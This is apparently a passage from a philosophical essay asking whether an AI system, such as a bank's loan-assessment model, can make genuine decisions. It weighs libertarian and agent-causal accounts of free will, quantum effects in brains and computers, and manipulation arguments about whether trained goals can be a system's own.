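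Engineers could probably build a machine with the structure Kane describes. The bank's system might run two processes, one building a case for approval and the other a case for refusal. They would interfere with each other by competing for the same memory, and noise from a photon chip would affect which finished first. Whichever recommendation resulted, part of the system would have been working towards it. But it is doubtful whether either process would be trying to do anything. The businesswoman cares about her career and about the victim, and she would regret failing either. If the two processes have nothing like this at stake, the machine lacks the motives Kane's account requires, and a better source of chance would not supply them.

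### The agent as a cause

Other libertarians think that events in a person's brain, determined or not, can never amount to her making a choice. On the agent-causal view, which Thomas Reid held in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm revived in the 1960s, the person herself causes a free decision. When a stone breaks a window, we can say more precisely that an event, the stone's striking the glass, caused the damage. Agent-causalists deny that we can always replace a person with an event in this way. The officer causes her decision, her reasons incline her towards it, and no earlier event makes her cause it. Premise 2 requires a subject who causes decisions in this way.

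Van Inwagen thinks the replays are just as much of a problem for this view. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes from a later version of his argument, in which God replays a decision by a woman called Marie. In 30% of the replays, she causes the crucial event in her brain. Even if we call Marie the cause, whether she will cause it next time seems just as much a matter of chance.

Agent-causalists answer that having control is causing something in this way, so Marie has control in every replay in which she causes the event, whatever the totals are. They can fairly add that anyone who demands a further fact to explain why she caused it is asking for something close to determinism. But it is hard to say what her causing the event consists of, because the brain events and their probabilities would be the same if she caused nothing and the event merely happened. Van Inwagen concluded that we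 have free will and that it remains a mystery.

Whether a machine could be an agent-cause depends on where the power comes from. If only immaterial souls have it, a machine would need a soul. Timothy O'Connor, a recent defender of the view, thinks the power could emerge from matter organised in the right way, and if so, it is hard to see why the matter would have to be alive. A classical program leaves no room for the power, since the machine's earlier state already fixes each result. A photon chip does leave room, but so does a Geiger counter, so this alone doesn't make the chip an agent-cause. An agent-cause that always obeyed the Born rule would leave no trace, so we couldn't test for one in the bank's machine or in the officer.

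### A machine that wanders through its memory

Hans Briegel, a physicist in Innsbruck, accepts in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) that randomness alone doesn't make an agent free. An agent that was the slave of a deterministic program merely becomes the slave of a random one, a phrase he credits to Sandu Popescu. But he thinks randomness can do more in a certain kind of memory, as in his design, projective simulation. A revised paper, *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom* (2012), brought the design to a wider audience.

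The memory is a network of "clips", which are short fragments of experience, such as seeing an arrow or moving left. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) illustrates it with a game in which a robot guards a row of doors. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one door to the left or right. The robot has to block the door the attacker moves to, but it doesn't know at first what the arrows mean. Each round has four steps.

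1. The robot sees an arrow, which activates the clip for that arrow.
2. The active clip activates another clip at random. Each connection has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total for all the connections leading out of that clip.
3. The process may wander through several clips. When it reaches the clip for a movement, the robot makes that movement.
4. If the robot blocks the attacker, the connection it used gains 1 in weight. All the weights also drift back towards their starting value, at a rate that represents forgetting.

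Both movements start with a weight of 1, so the robot initially responds to a left arrow by going left half the time. If it never forgets, after eight successful moves to the left the weights are 9 and 1, and the probability of going left is 0.9. Briegel and De las Cuevas simulated 1,000 robots and had the attacker reverse the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. On average, the forgetful robots blocked less reliably than the others before the reversal but adapted to it sooner.

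The robot can also reflect before it moves. Each connection has a tag recording whether it led to a reward last time. If the process reaches a movement without a good tag, the robot can go back to the arrow and try again. If the right movement has a good tag and each attempt reaches it with probability *p*, the robot makes that movement within *R* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*. With *p* at 0.9, a second attempt raises this to 0.99. The more the robot reflects, the more predictable its behaviour becomes, even though every step still depends on chance.

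In a more advanced version, the robot also varies and combines clips, producing episodes that never happened. These can lead to real movements, just as memories can. Briegel sees this as a primitive form of creativity, because the machine tries out possible futures before it acts. The random changes produce variations on what has worked before, whereas in an ordinary circuit they might turn the calculation into nonsense. He adds that people could in principle build free robots even if human freedom is an illusion.

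Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller later used the model in their book, *Projective Simulation in Action*, to explain how agency, which they treat as a precondition of free will, fits into the physical world. Schmidtke (2025) reports in *Can a quantum system have agency?*, a University of Konstanz notice about the book, that they see quantum indeterminism as the key to genuine agency. Briegel and Müller had already argued that we can attribute a particular action to such a machine even if nothing determined it.

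Briegel and Müller reply that van Inwagen treats the agent as a point at which chance strikes. In the robot, an action comes from many small steps, and the robot's own history has set the odds of each. Suppose the process reaches one memory with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and these lead to a move to the left with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The overall probability of going left is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.6. Briegel and Müller accept that we can often calculate such a figure, but they say that it leaves the agent out, because no single lottery takes place inside the robot. They also doubt that a replay is well defined, since a cosmic ray might hit the robot in one replay and not in another.

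The number of steps seems to matter little. The bank could replace its single draw with ten coin tosses without gaining any control over the result. Van Inwagen could also exclude cosmic rays from his story. The appeal to history is stronger because it explains why the robot's actions suit its past, whereas a lottery result doesn't reflect the ticket holder's past in this way. However, a robot using seeded pseudo-random numbers would have the same kind of history, and Briegel and Müller concede that it would behave similarly in most situations. So the robot's memory, learning and habit of trying things out in advance make the action its own, and none of these requires an undetermined future.

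If that is right, some language models may have the same status. A model that writes several hundred words of reasoning before making a recommendation also takes a long random walk, and its training has set the odds. Unlike the robot's, its parameters don't change as it works. Melnikova and Surov would say that if a photon chip drove either machine, only a particle in the chip could be the subject. Briegel and Müller attribute the action to the whole machine, which is more plausible because only the whole machine has learned anything about doors or loans.

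### A subject in every electron

Premise 2 applies to every open outcome, and most of these have nothing to do with brains. In a gram of radium, about 37 billion nuclei decay every second. If each decay is open until it happens and a subject settles it, the gram contains 37 billion decisions a second, and by Melnikova and Surov's fifth definition each of those subjects feels something about its alternatives. An advantage of this view is that nobody has to say when in evolution choosing began. But someone who accepts that dogs and bees choose can still have serious objections to saying that electrons do, although a note in *Subjectness of Intelligence* suggests that this sort of view should trouble only people who deny free choice altogether or reserve it for humans.

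Melnikova and Surov define behaviour as the set of decisions that one individual makes. In quantum theory, all electrons are exactly alike, so swapping two of them gives the same physical situation. When two electrons collide and fly apart, there is generally no fact about which is which. If so, there may be no individual electron whose earlier and later choices could form a pattern of behaviour.

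Entangled photons cause another problem. If Alice and Bob, the two experimenters in Bell's set-up, turn their filters to the same angle, quantum theory predicts that their results will always agree. The two photons therefore have only one outcome to settle between them, and if Alice's photon settles it, Bob's has nothing left to choose. When the laboratories are far enough apart, observers moving at different speeds will disagree about which measurement came first, so neither photon is a better candidate for the subject of the decision. Melnikova and Surov could treat the pair as a single subject, but that subject would be spread over two laboratories, and its decision would have no definite time.

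The officer's own decision is even harder to explain. If thousands of open events in her synapses contribute to a refusal, then by premise 2 each event has a subject. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. In the same way, thousands of small subjects that know nothing about the applicant don't obviously amount to one person who chose to refuse her. Philosophers who believe that matter is conscious have proposed various ways that small subjects could combine into large ones. But if subjects combine whenever open events jointly produce a result, a machine with a thousand photon chips would also be one large subject, and Melnikova and Surov would have to accept that it makes its own decisions.

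### Those who think nobody is free

Free-will sceptics accept much of the luck objection and also reject compatibilism. Galen Strawson argues that nobody is ultimately responsible, because nobody made themselves. His argument doesn't depend on whether the future is open. If the officer chose to be the way she is, she made that choice because of the way she was before. However far back we go, we never reach a choice for which she was ultimately responsible. If an undetermined event made her more callous, she didn't choose that either. The same reasoning applies to a model whose parameters come from training.

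Pereboom is more cautious about agent causation. He thinks that it would give people the freedom that desert requires and may well be coherent, but that our best physics gives us no reason to believe in it and some reason to doubt it. Since he also thinks that neither determinism nor mere chance leaves room for desert, he concludes that probably nobody deserves blame, though not that nobody deliberates or makes choices. A sceptic of this kind can agree that the officer decided to refuse the loan, and ask separately whether the model made a decision.

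In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky traces an action back through the neurons that fired a second earlier, that morning's hormones, and the person's childhood, genes and culture. He finds no point at which a will free of these causes could have intervened. He thinks that quantum effects are too small to influence behaviour, and that if they did, they would make it random, not free. His evidence is a strong case against a will independent of biology, but he needs a further argument against compatibilists, who never claimed that anyone has such a will.

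The main reply to the sceptics is that they ask for more than blame has ever required. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1962 that we stop resenting someone for particular reasons, such as learning that she didn't know what she was doing, that somebody pushed her, or that she is a small child. If the officer refused a loan because a colleague had handed her a forged file, we would blame the colleague. Determinism wouldn't mean that every file was forged, so it wouldn't give everybody this excuse.

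Sceptics can answer that a bad character is rather like a forged file, because the officer chose neither. But the officer with the forged file would have treated the applicant fairly if it had been accurate, so we can't infer from her refusal how she treats people. A callous officer would refuse the applicant unfairly even with all the facts in front of her. It is much less clear whether she therefore deserves to suffer, and the sceptics may be right about that. But even Pereboom sees a point in blame that aims to change what someone does next, and the officer, unlike a model with fixed parameters, can learn from it.

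## Whether brains and computers resolve different kinds of uncertainty

Melnikova and Surov's argument depends on a physical difference between the loan officer's brain and the bank's computer. Their third premise is that human decisions settle open quantum outcomes, and their fourth is that classical computers never do. Even if quantum outcomes are open, we still have to find out whether the loan officer's verdict depends on them and whether the model's does.

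### How long a superposition lasts in a brain

The simplest way for premise 3 to be true would be for the officer's brain to hold "approve" and "refuse" in superposition until she decides. The main obstacle is decoherence. When a system in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, information about which alternative it is in spreads into them, and the phase relation between the alternatives stops having any observable effect. In the density matrix, the off-diagonal entries shrink towards zero.

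*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculates how quickly this would happen. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, about a million sodium ions would each be in a superposition of two positions about 10 nanometres apart, one inside the neuron's membrane and one outside. A single collision with a water molecule locates an ion to within about 0.03 nanometres, which is more than enough to destroy its superposition. With a million ions constantly colliding, the neuron's superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

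Tegmark also considered microtubules, the hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that microtubules carry out quantum computations, which end when gravity collapses the superposition. Tegmark estimated that a superposed microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński reply that Max Tegmark tested the wrong model. He assumed an electrical disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In the Penrose–Hameroff model, the atomic nuclei in a protein shift by only about the width of a nucleus, roughly ten million times less. They also point out that his formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, whereas quantum devices usually have to be kept very cold.

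| Process | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Superposed neuron, according to Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Superposed microtubule, according to Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superposed microtubule, recalculated by Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with ordered water and gel around it | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Brain processes involved in thought | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

The recalculated time is still at least ten times too short. Only the fourth figure, which is a theoretical estimate rather than a measurement, is long enough. It assumes that the cell's energy supply orders the surrounding water faster than decoherence can disrupt that order, much as a power supply keeps a laser running. Rosa and Faber conclude in *Quantum Models of Mind* that the Penrose–Hameroff model is incompatible with decoherence, but they don't accept that Tegmark has ruled out every kind of quantum brain. There is no dispute about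 neurons, since Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of firing and resting are unlikely.

Nobody has yet shown that a superposition in a living neuron lasts long enough to affect what the neuron does. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but an ordinary chemical role would explain the delay just as well as a quantum one.

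### Open events without lasting superpositions

Premise 3 could be true even if Tegmark is right. Decoherence destroys the phase relation between two alternatives, but it doesn't select one of them. After a water molecule has hit the superposed ion, quantum theory still gives only probabilities for which side of the membrane the ion is on. If quantum outcomes are open, this one is too. The officer's verdict could therefore depend on open events even if no superposition in her brain lasted a trillionth of a second. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark that borrows his title, defends a theory of mind and brain that assumes strong decoherence and doesn't use the effects that quantum computers rely on.

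However, this version of premise 3 conflicts with Surov and Melnikova's use of coherence as a measure of freedom, because decoherence reduces coherence almost to zero. By that measure, Tegmark's figures imply that the officer has hardly any freedom. Surov and Melnikova could drop the measure, but they would then lose their method of distinguishing a free choice from ignorance when the probabilities are the same.

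Like Aaronson, they also need tiny events to be capable of growing until they change what a person does, and some are. In 2016 a group in Vienna sent single photons into volunteers' eyes and asked in which of two short periods each photon had arrived. The volunteers were right 51.6% of the time overall, and about 60% of the time when they felt most confident. So a single quantum event can sometimes affect what a person says, at least in a dark room with no other cues.

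Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra impulse in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra impulses in the neurons it connects to. Small disturbances therefore spread quickly. But they took this as a sign that the cortex is very noisy and has to rely on the average activity of many neurons. If so, most small disturbances would make no difference. An open event might change the officer's verdict when she is undecided, but it would rarely lead her to approve someone who had submitted a forged payslip. So premise 3 may hold for some human decisions, probably the close ones.

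### Quantum mathematics in human judgement

Psychologists have found patterns in people's answers that resemble quantum probabilities, and these might seem to offer more direct support. In *Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition*, Khrennikov (2026) distinguishes two kinds of theory that use the same mathematics. In theories of genuine quantum cognition, physical quantum processes in the brain produce thought. Theories of quantum-like cognition use quantum probability to describe judgements without assuming such processes.

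One example comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992. Students imagined that they had just taken a gamble with even odds and could take it again. About 69% chose to play again if they knew they had won the first time, and 59% if they knew they had lost. Since these were equally likely, we would expect about 64% to play again if they didn't know the result, but only 36% did. In classical probability, the overall chance of an action A is an average over the two possible circumstances, B and not-B. Khrennikov adds an interference term:

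P(A) = P(B)P(A|B) + P(not-B)P(A|not-B) + 2 cos θ √[P(B)P(A|B)P(not-B)P(A|not-B)].

Here P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. The first two terms sum to 0.64 and the square root is 0.319, so the formula gives 0.36 if cos θ is about −0.44. But θ is chosen to fit the result, so the formula describes the students' reluctance without explaining it. They may simply have wanted a reason to play again that they could put into words.

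The order of questions provides a stricter test. In September 1997 Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, with half asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Among those with an opinion, coming second helped Clinton and hurt Gore. Zheng Wang and colleagues (2014) used quantum probability to predict, without fitting any number to the data, that the share of people who give the same answer about both men should not depend on the order. That share was about 78% in both orders, and the prediction also held closely across 70 national surveys.

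David Kellen and colleagues showed in 2018 that classical models can also produce this result. Suppose 50% of people think Clinton and Gore are both honest, 20% think neither is, 25% think only Gore is, and 5% think only Clinton is. Suppose also that 30% of people repeat their first answer when they hear the second question, perhaps to seem consistent. Although everyone has a fixed opinion of both men, the resulting figures are close to the poll's.

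| Answer | Gallup poll | Model with repeated answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton is honest, asked first | 53% | 55% |
| Clinton is honest, asked second | 59% | 61% |
| Gore is honest, asked first | 76% | 75% |
| Gore is honest, asked second | 67% | 69% |
| Same answer about both, Clinton first | 78% | 79% |
| Same answer about both, Gore first | 78% | 79% |

A few lines of code with a fixed seed could generate the last column. Khrennikov himself wants to run quantum-like models on ordinary computers so that robots will behave more like people. If this can be done, we can't tell from the patterns in people's answers whether anything in their brains was undetermined.

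### Similar statistics in language models

Language models already produce some of these patterns, although nobody built quantum mathematics into them. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test they had earlier given to 81 people. The test imitates the experiments on Bell's inequality. Each question offers two animals (a horse and a bear, or a tiger and a cat) and two sounds (growling and whinnying, or snorting and meowing), and asks which combination of animal and sound is the best example of "the animal acts". The pairs correspond to the filter settings, and Aerts and colleagues combine the answers into a quantity like S, which stays between −2 and 2 in classical models of the kind Bell considered.

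| Who answered | Value of S |
| --- | --- |
| 81 people | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT, told to use imagination | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT, without that instruction | 3.09 |
| Gemini, told to use imagination | 2.12 |
| Gemini, without that instruction | 4 |

Two of these values are higher than 2.83, the maximum that quantum theory allows, so the models' answers don't follow quantum statistics any better than classical ones. It is also easy to exceed 2. The four sentences "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows", one for each combination of pairs, score 4.

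The list can do this because whoever wrote it saw both pairs together. In a Bell experiment, a local theory doesn't let Alice's result depend on Bob's setting. But here, people chose the tiger 86% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, and only 23% of the time when they were snorting and meowing, because cats meow. In *Reply to comments on quantum structure in human and AI-generated language*, two members of the team, Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), answer that by entanglement they mean a connection between things, which in language is a connection of meaning. They also accept that future tests should use independent sessions, and call their results a first comparison. Their broader use of the word may help in studying language, but it means the score gives no reason to infer a physical quantum state.

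Aerts and colleagues also compared word frequencies with two formulas from physics, one for classical particles and one for bosons, such as photons, which tend to occupy the same state. They treated each word as a particle and gave the most common words the lowest energies. In a Winnie-the-Pooh story of 2,861 words that Gemini wrote, "to" appeared 87 times. The boson formula predicts 78 and the classical one 22. The boson formula fits less well for "a", which appeared 132 times. It predicts 185, while the classical formula predicts only 23. However, shuffling the words would leave their frequencies, and therefore the fit, unchanged. Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini agree that the fit can't establish meaning by itself, and that a model isn't quantum just because it represents words as vectors, since classical physics uses vectors too.

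These results make it hard to argue from statistics that something is the subject of a decision. If the patterns were evidence that something settles open outcomes, they would also be evidence of this in ordinary computers running language models, which would cast doubt on premise 4. If they aren't, as the list of four sentences suggests, then finding them in people doesn't support premise 3.

### Noise inside ordinary computers

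Premise 4 seems safe as long as a computer only follows its program. Melnikova and Surov call classical AI "entirely deterministic" and say that programmers routinely fix the seeds of their pseudo-random numbers so that others can reproduce the results. Researchers often do fix the seed, but if nobody supplies one, a program commonly gets it from the operating system, which derives it from physical events such as the exact timing of key presses and the arrival of network traffic.

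Many modern processors also contain a hardware random number generator. In Intel's design, the processor repeatedly balances a small circuit between 0 and 1, and thermal noise, the motion of electrons due to heat, tips it to one side. The processor scrambles the resulting bits and uses them to seed an ordinary pseudo-random generator. The bank's model might therefore depend on physical noise every time it starts, even though the bank has bought no quantum equipment. Whether this contradicts premise 4 depends on whether thermal noise is open or merely unknown.

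A language model's answers vary for reasons besides physical noise. At temperature zero the program makes no random draws, but the same prompt can still lead to different answers. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked one model 1,000 times to tell them about Richard Feynman and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 fragments of words. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

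The cause was rounding. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of the additions depended on how many other requests the model's computer was handling at the same time, and the tiny differences sometimes changed the highest-scoring word. When He and colleagues made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. This supports Melnikova and Surov, because the apparent spontaneity was a calculation with an input that nobody had noticed.

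Other variation comes from physical disturbances rather than calculation. A particle from a cosmic ray or a decaying atom can turn a 0 in a computer's memory into a 1. In a Belgian election in 2003, a computer in Schaerbeek gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That is 2 to the power of 12, exactly what one flipped bit would add, and investigators suspected a stray particle. Melnikova and Surov set such errors aside in a footnote, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe how computers normally work. But they also say that a single quantum component guarantees that no deterministic algorithm lies behind a system's operation. By that standard, nearly every computer seems to qualify, because a decaying atom can disturb its memory chips.

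They could answer that a photon chip supplies open outcomes by design, whereas a flipped bit is a fault that engineers try to correct. This is a real difference, but their definition of a decision requires only that an objective uncertainty be resolved, whether or not by design, and a radioactive atom that decays near a memory chip resolves one.

### Coin flips and football matches

Thermal noise matters more than rare faults because it is everywhere. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that thermal noise is quantum in origin, as is every other kind of chance that we successfully describe with probabilities. They start with collisions between balls. In quantum theory, a ball can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so how squarely it will hit the next ball is always slightly uncertain. A small difference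 in how two balls meet makes a larger difference in where they go, so the uncertainty grows with each collision.

For billiard balls, the initial uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. If the balls have a radius of 2.9 centimetres and travel a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions, the uncertainty is as large as a ball's radius, so quantum theory does not determine which ball will be hit next. Albrecht and Phillips did the same calculation for other systems.

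| System | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
| --- | --- |
| Air | Fewer than 1 |
| Water at body temperature | Fewer than 1 |
| Billiard balls | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 25 |

They then apply this to a coin flip. Moving water molecules jostle the proteins that open and close a neuron's channels, which makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond. If the hand moves at 5 metres per second and the toss adds another 5, the coin's time in the air is uncertain by about 0.7 milliseconds. They estimate that the coin makes about half a turn in those 0.7 milliseconds, enough to change heads into tails.

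The argument about coin tosses is weaker. Albrecht and Phillips's figures imply that a coin one centimetre across turns more than 600 times a second, while coins in ordinary tosses turn only a few dozen times a second. At 40 turns a second, the same uncertainty would amount to about 0.03 of a turn and would affect only tosses that were already close. Albrecht and Phillips say that their model leaves out significant factors and that they are offering a plausibility argument. Variation in how hard the thumb pushes could supply the rest of the uncertainty. This problem with the coin doesn't affect their results for air and water, but those results depend on the interpretation of quantum theory. In pilot-wave theory, particles' exact positions determine the outcome of every collision in advance.

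Albrecht and Phillips also say that even if a computer were so well engineered that quantum fluctuations never disturbed its calculations, quantum uncertainty would still enter when somebody set up its initial state. They make a similar argument about betting on the digits of pi. The millionth digit is already fixed, so the bet is fair only because nobody picks the position with the digit in mind. They trace that independence to noise in the neurons of whoever picks the position. If an employee at the bank chooses the seed 3 on a whim, her choice may have been open, even though everything after it was fixed.

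Melnikova and Surov can't easily dismiss this argument, because premise 3 depends on it. They say the result of a future football match is objectively open. If so, the likely reasons are those Albrecht and Phillips describe, such as noise in the players' nerves and turbulence in the air around the ball. The same kind of noise in the officer's neurons is also the most plausible way for open events to affect her verdict. But a computer's hardware random number generator also uses thermal noise. If thermal noise is open, premise 4 is false of many ordinary computers. If it isn't, premise 4 is safer, but premise 3 requires another source of openness in the brain. The best-known candidate is a protected superposition like the one Hagan and colleagues defend.

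Computers also receive open events from outside. A program that updates betting odds during a match receives news of goals that nothing had fixed beforehand, and the bank's model reads letters whose wording the applicants may have chosen freely. Even the rounding differences that He and colleagues found depended on when other people sent their requests. Melnikova and Surov can reply that the striker settles whether there is a goal, and the program only processes the score. This seems right, but then the answer depends on where they draw the boundary of the system. When a synapse in the officer's brain releases its chemical signal or fails to, the rest of her brain also receives a settled result. So if they count the synapse as part of the officer, they should also count the noise generator as part of the computer.

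### Three runs of the same model

A thought experiment can isolate what premise 4 is supposed to track. The bank runs its model three times on 1,000 applications, each with the probabilities from the earlier example, including 0.245 for "refuse". In the first run, the random numbers come from a high-quality pseudo-random generator with a stored 256-bit seed. In the second, they come from a chip that measures photons, and the bank records the numbers. In the third, the bank reuses the recorded numbers.

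The first two runs should each contain about 245 refusals, give or take about 14. A tester who saw only the recommendations could look for a seed that reproduced one of the lists. The 1,000 recommendations contain about 1,200 bits of information, far more than the seed, so a match would almost certainly mean she had found the right run. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Unless somebody discovers a weakness in the generator, no feasible test of the recommendations can tell the first two runs apart.

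On Melnikova and Surov's theory, only the second run contains decisions. The third run is even more awkward for the theory, because it produces the same recommendations as the second from the same numbers by the same steps, and differs only in when the photons were measured. Devices of this kind can also store their random bits for a moment before a program retrieves them. If the chip did so, the photon's outcome would have been settled before the model processed the application.

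Their best answer is that two things can differ even if they have the same effects. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a real one, but it is still a forgery. People would also care whether a lottery had used the stored seed or the photon chip, because anyone who had seen the seed could have known the winning ticket in advance. The distinction is physical, since inspecting the machine would reveal which source it used, so premise 4 can be true even if the recommendations don't reflect it.

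They can add that the decision in the second run was not about the loan, because the photon doesn't respond to the question, just as their atom in a magnetic field doesn't. We should therefore expect the model to treat applicants the same way in all three runs, so the position is consistent.

But the same answer applies to the officer, since a channel in one of her neurons responds only to the local voltage and the water molecules around it. For her verdict to be a decision about the applicant, the open event would have to respond to the applicant's whole situation. Melnikova and Surov think people can do this because they represent such situations in their Hilbert space, the mathematical space of possible quantum states. If this is a claim about physics, it seems to require a quantum state that extends across much of the brain and lasts as long as a thought. Tegmark's calculations make such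 a state very unlikely. If the claim is only that quantum mathematics describes her judgements well, an ordinary computer could meet the same condition.

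## Whether a trained system's goals can be its own

Another objection is that other people gave the bank's model its goals. Its developer chose the training text and decided which answers to reward, and the bank wrote its instructions. If the model only serves goals they gave it, it seems to be carrying out their decision, however carefully it weighs an application. This objection doesn't depend on whether the future is open, so a compatibilist who has rejected premise 5 still has to answer it.

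### Agents made to order

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) grants that engineers might one day build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but argues that the robot might still lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of how it came to have those values. This argument avoids the usual exchange, in which critics of robot responsibility name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation.

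The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but has concluded after years of reflection that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

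On Mele's account, a value is not authentically a person's own if something compelled her to have it and she didn't arrange the compulsion herself. A value is compelled only if she can't shed it, because her psychology stops her from doing anything that would enable her to. Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it can't shed. The agent had no earlier values to override, but Mele says we can reasonably call these values compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position as the devil's agent.

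They don't think learning makes a difference. A robot needs some objective before it can learn, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything. That objective guides everything the robot learns, and the robot can't get rid of it. This argument assumes that the objective used in training becomes a goal of the trained system, which doesn't always follow. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but few people have that as their aim. Likewise, a training program adjusts the bank's model to predict text, but the model may end up with other goals or none, and it takes experiments to find out which.

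### Upbringing, evolution and a storm

People also get their aims from genes, parents and culture. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of outside determination matters, not the mere fact of it. They then need to explain how engineering a robot differs from raising a child.

Derk Pereboom, the sceptic about desert, devised four cases to show that no such difference can be found. In each, Professor Plum deliberates selfishly and decides to kill a man called White.

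| Case | Source of Plum's selfish reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | He grew up in a selfish society |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world |

Many people think that Plum isn't responsible in case 1. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a reply by Michael McKenna that starts from case 4. An open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum in that case is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should then be undecided about case 1 too. So the cases can't settle the matter unless we already have a firm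 view about one of them.

One proposed difference is that a manipulator intends the result. In another of Mele's cases, a goddess called Diana knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state. She creates a zygote that will become a man called Ernie, because she knows he will perform a certain action in 30 years. Parents never plan a child's actions so exactly. But De Marco and Cyr also discuss Natalie, a gentle woman who wakes up with a killer's values after an electromagnetic storm over her house, and then murders her neighbour. Nobody intended this, yet Natalie's new values seem no more her own than Beth's.

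Gudmunsen's thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, also rejects intention as the test, because someone who knowingly changes another person's values as a side effect has still manipulated her. It proposes that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what she does. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias use this term for the cause most reliably associated with the action across different circumstances. Diana's intervention is the causal source of what Ernie does. Parents rarely influence a child's actions so reliably, partly because evolved desires for food and company limit how far anyone can shape her, but artificial agents mostly lack this protection.

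But a storm is not an agent, so Natalie is autonomous by this test. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid that result by saying that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Evolution could then be a source too, which would make a person's fear of danger or taste for sugar as compelled as a robot's reward.

A more promising difference is that the dean and the storm destroyed values that Beth and Natalie already had. Evolution and early upbringing don't do this, and neither did Diana. As *Artificial Moral Agency* reports, John Martin Fischer accepts that Plum is responsible in case 2 for this kind of reason, and Mele thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. The original training of the bank's model is more like creating Ernie than brainwashing Beth. But if the model already had settled goals, retraining it to have different ones might be closer to what the dean did.

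The length of an agent's history probably matters less. Pereboom says it is irrelevant whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the killing. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers imaginary agents who have only just come into existence. He asks whether responsible agents need the right kind of past or need only lack the wrong kind. If they need only lack the wrong kind, starting each job without memories does not count against a language model.

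Time may still matter because it gives people a chance to revise their values. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can imagine this happening to a robot. The bank's model can generate arguments against its own recommendation, but doing so doesn't change its parameters. This is a real difference from the mercenary, though he must have judged his old life by some concern he already had, such as pity, which he hadn't chosen either.

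Adding chance to a system doesn't help make its goals its own. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case in which manipulators give a gentle woman called Paru a killer's values in a world that isn't deterministic. Until the last moment, she could kill either of her twin neighbours or fall unconscious. She kills one, and still doesn't seem responsible. So if the goals of the bank's model aren't its own, adding chance with a photon chip would not change that.

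Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories restrict their design more than others do. That seems right, because design need not involve the features that made Beth's case disturbing.

### Revising one's ultimate goals

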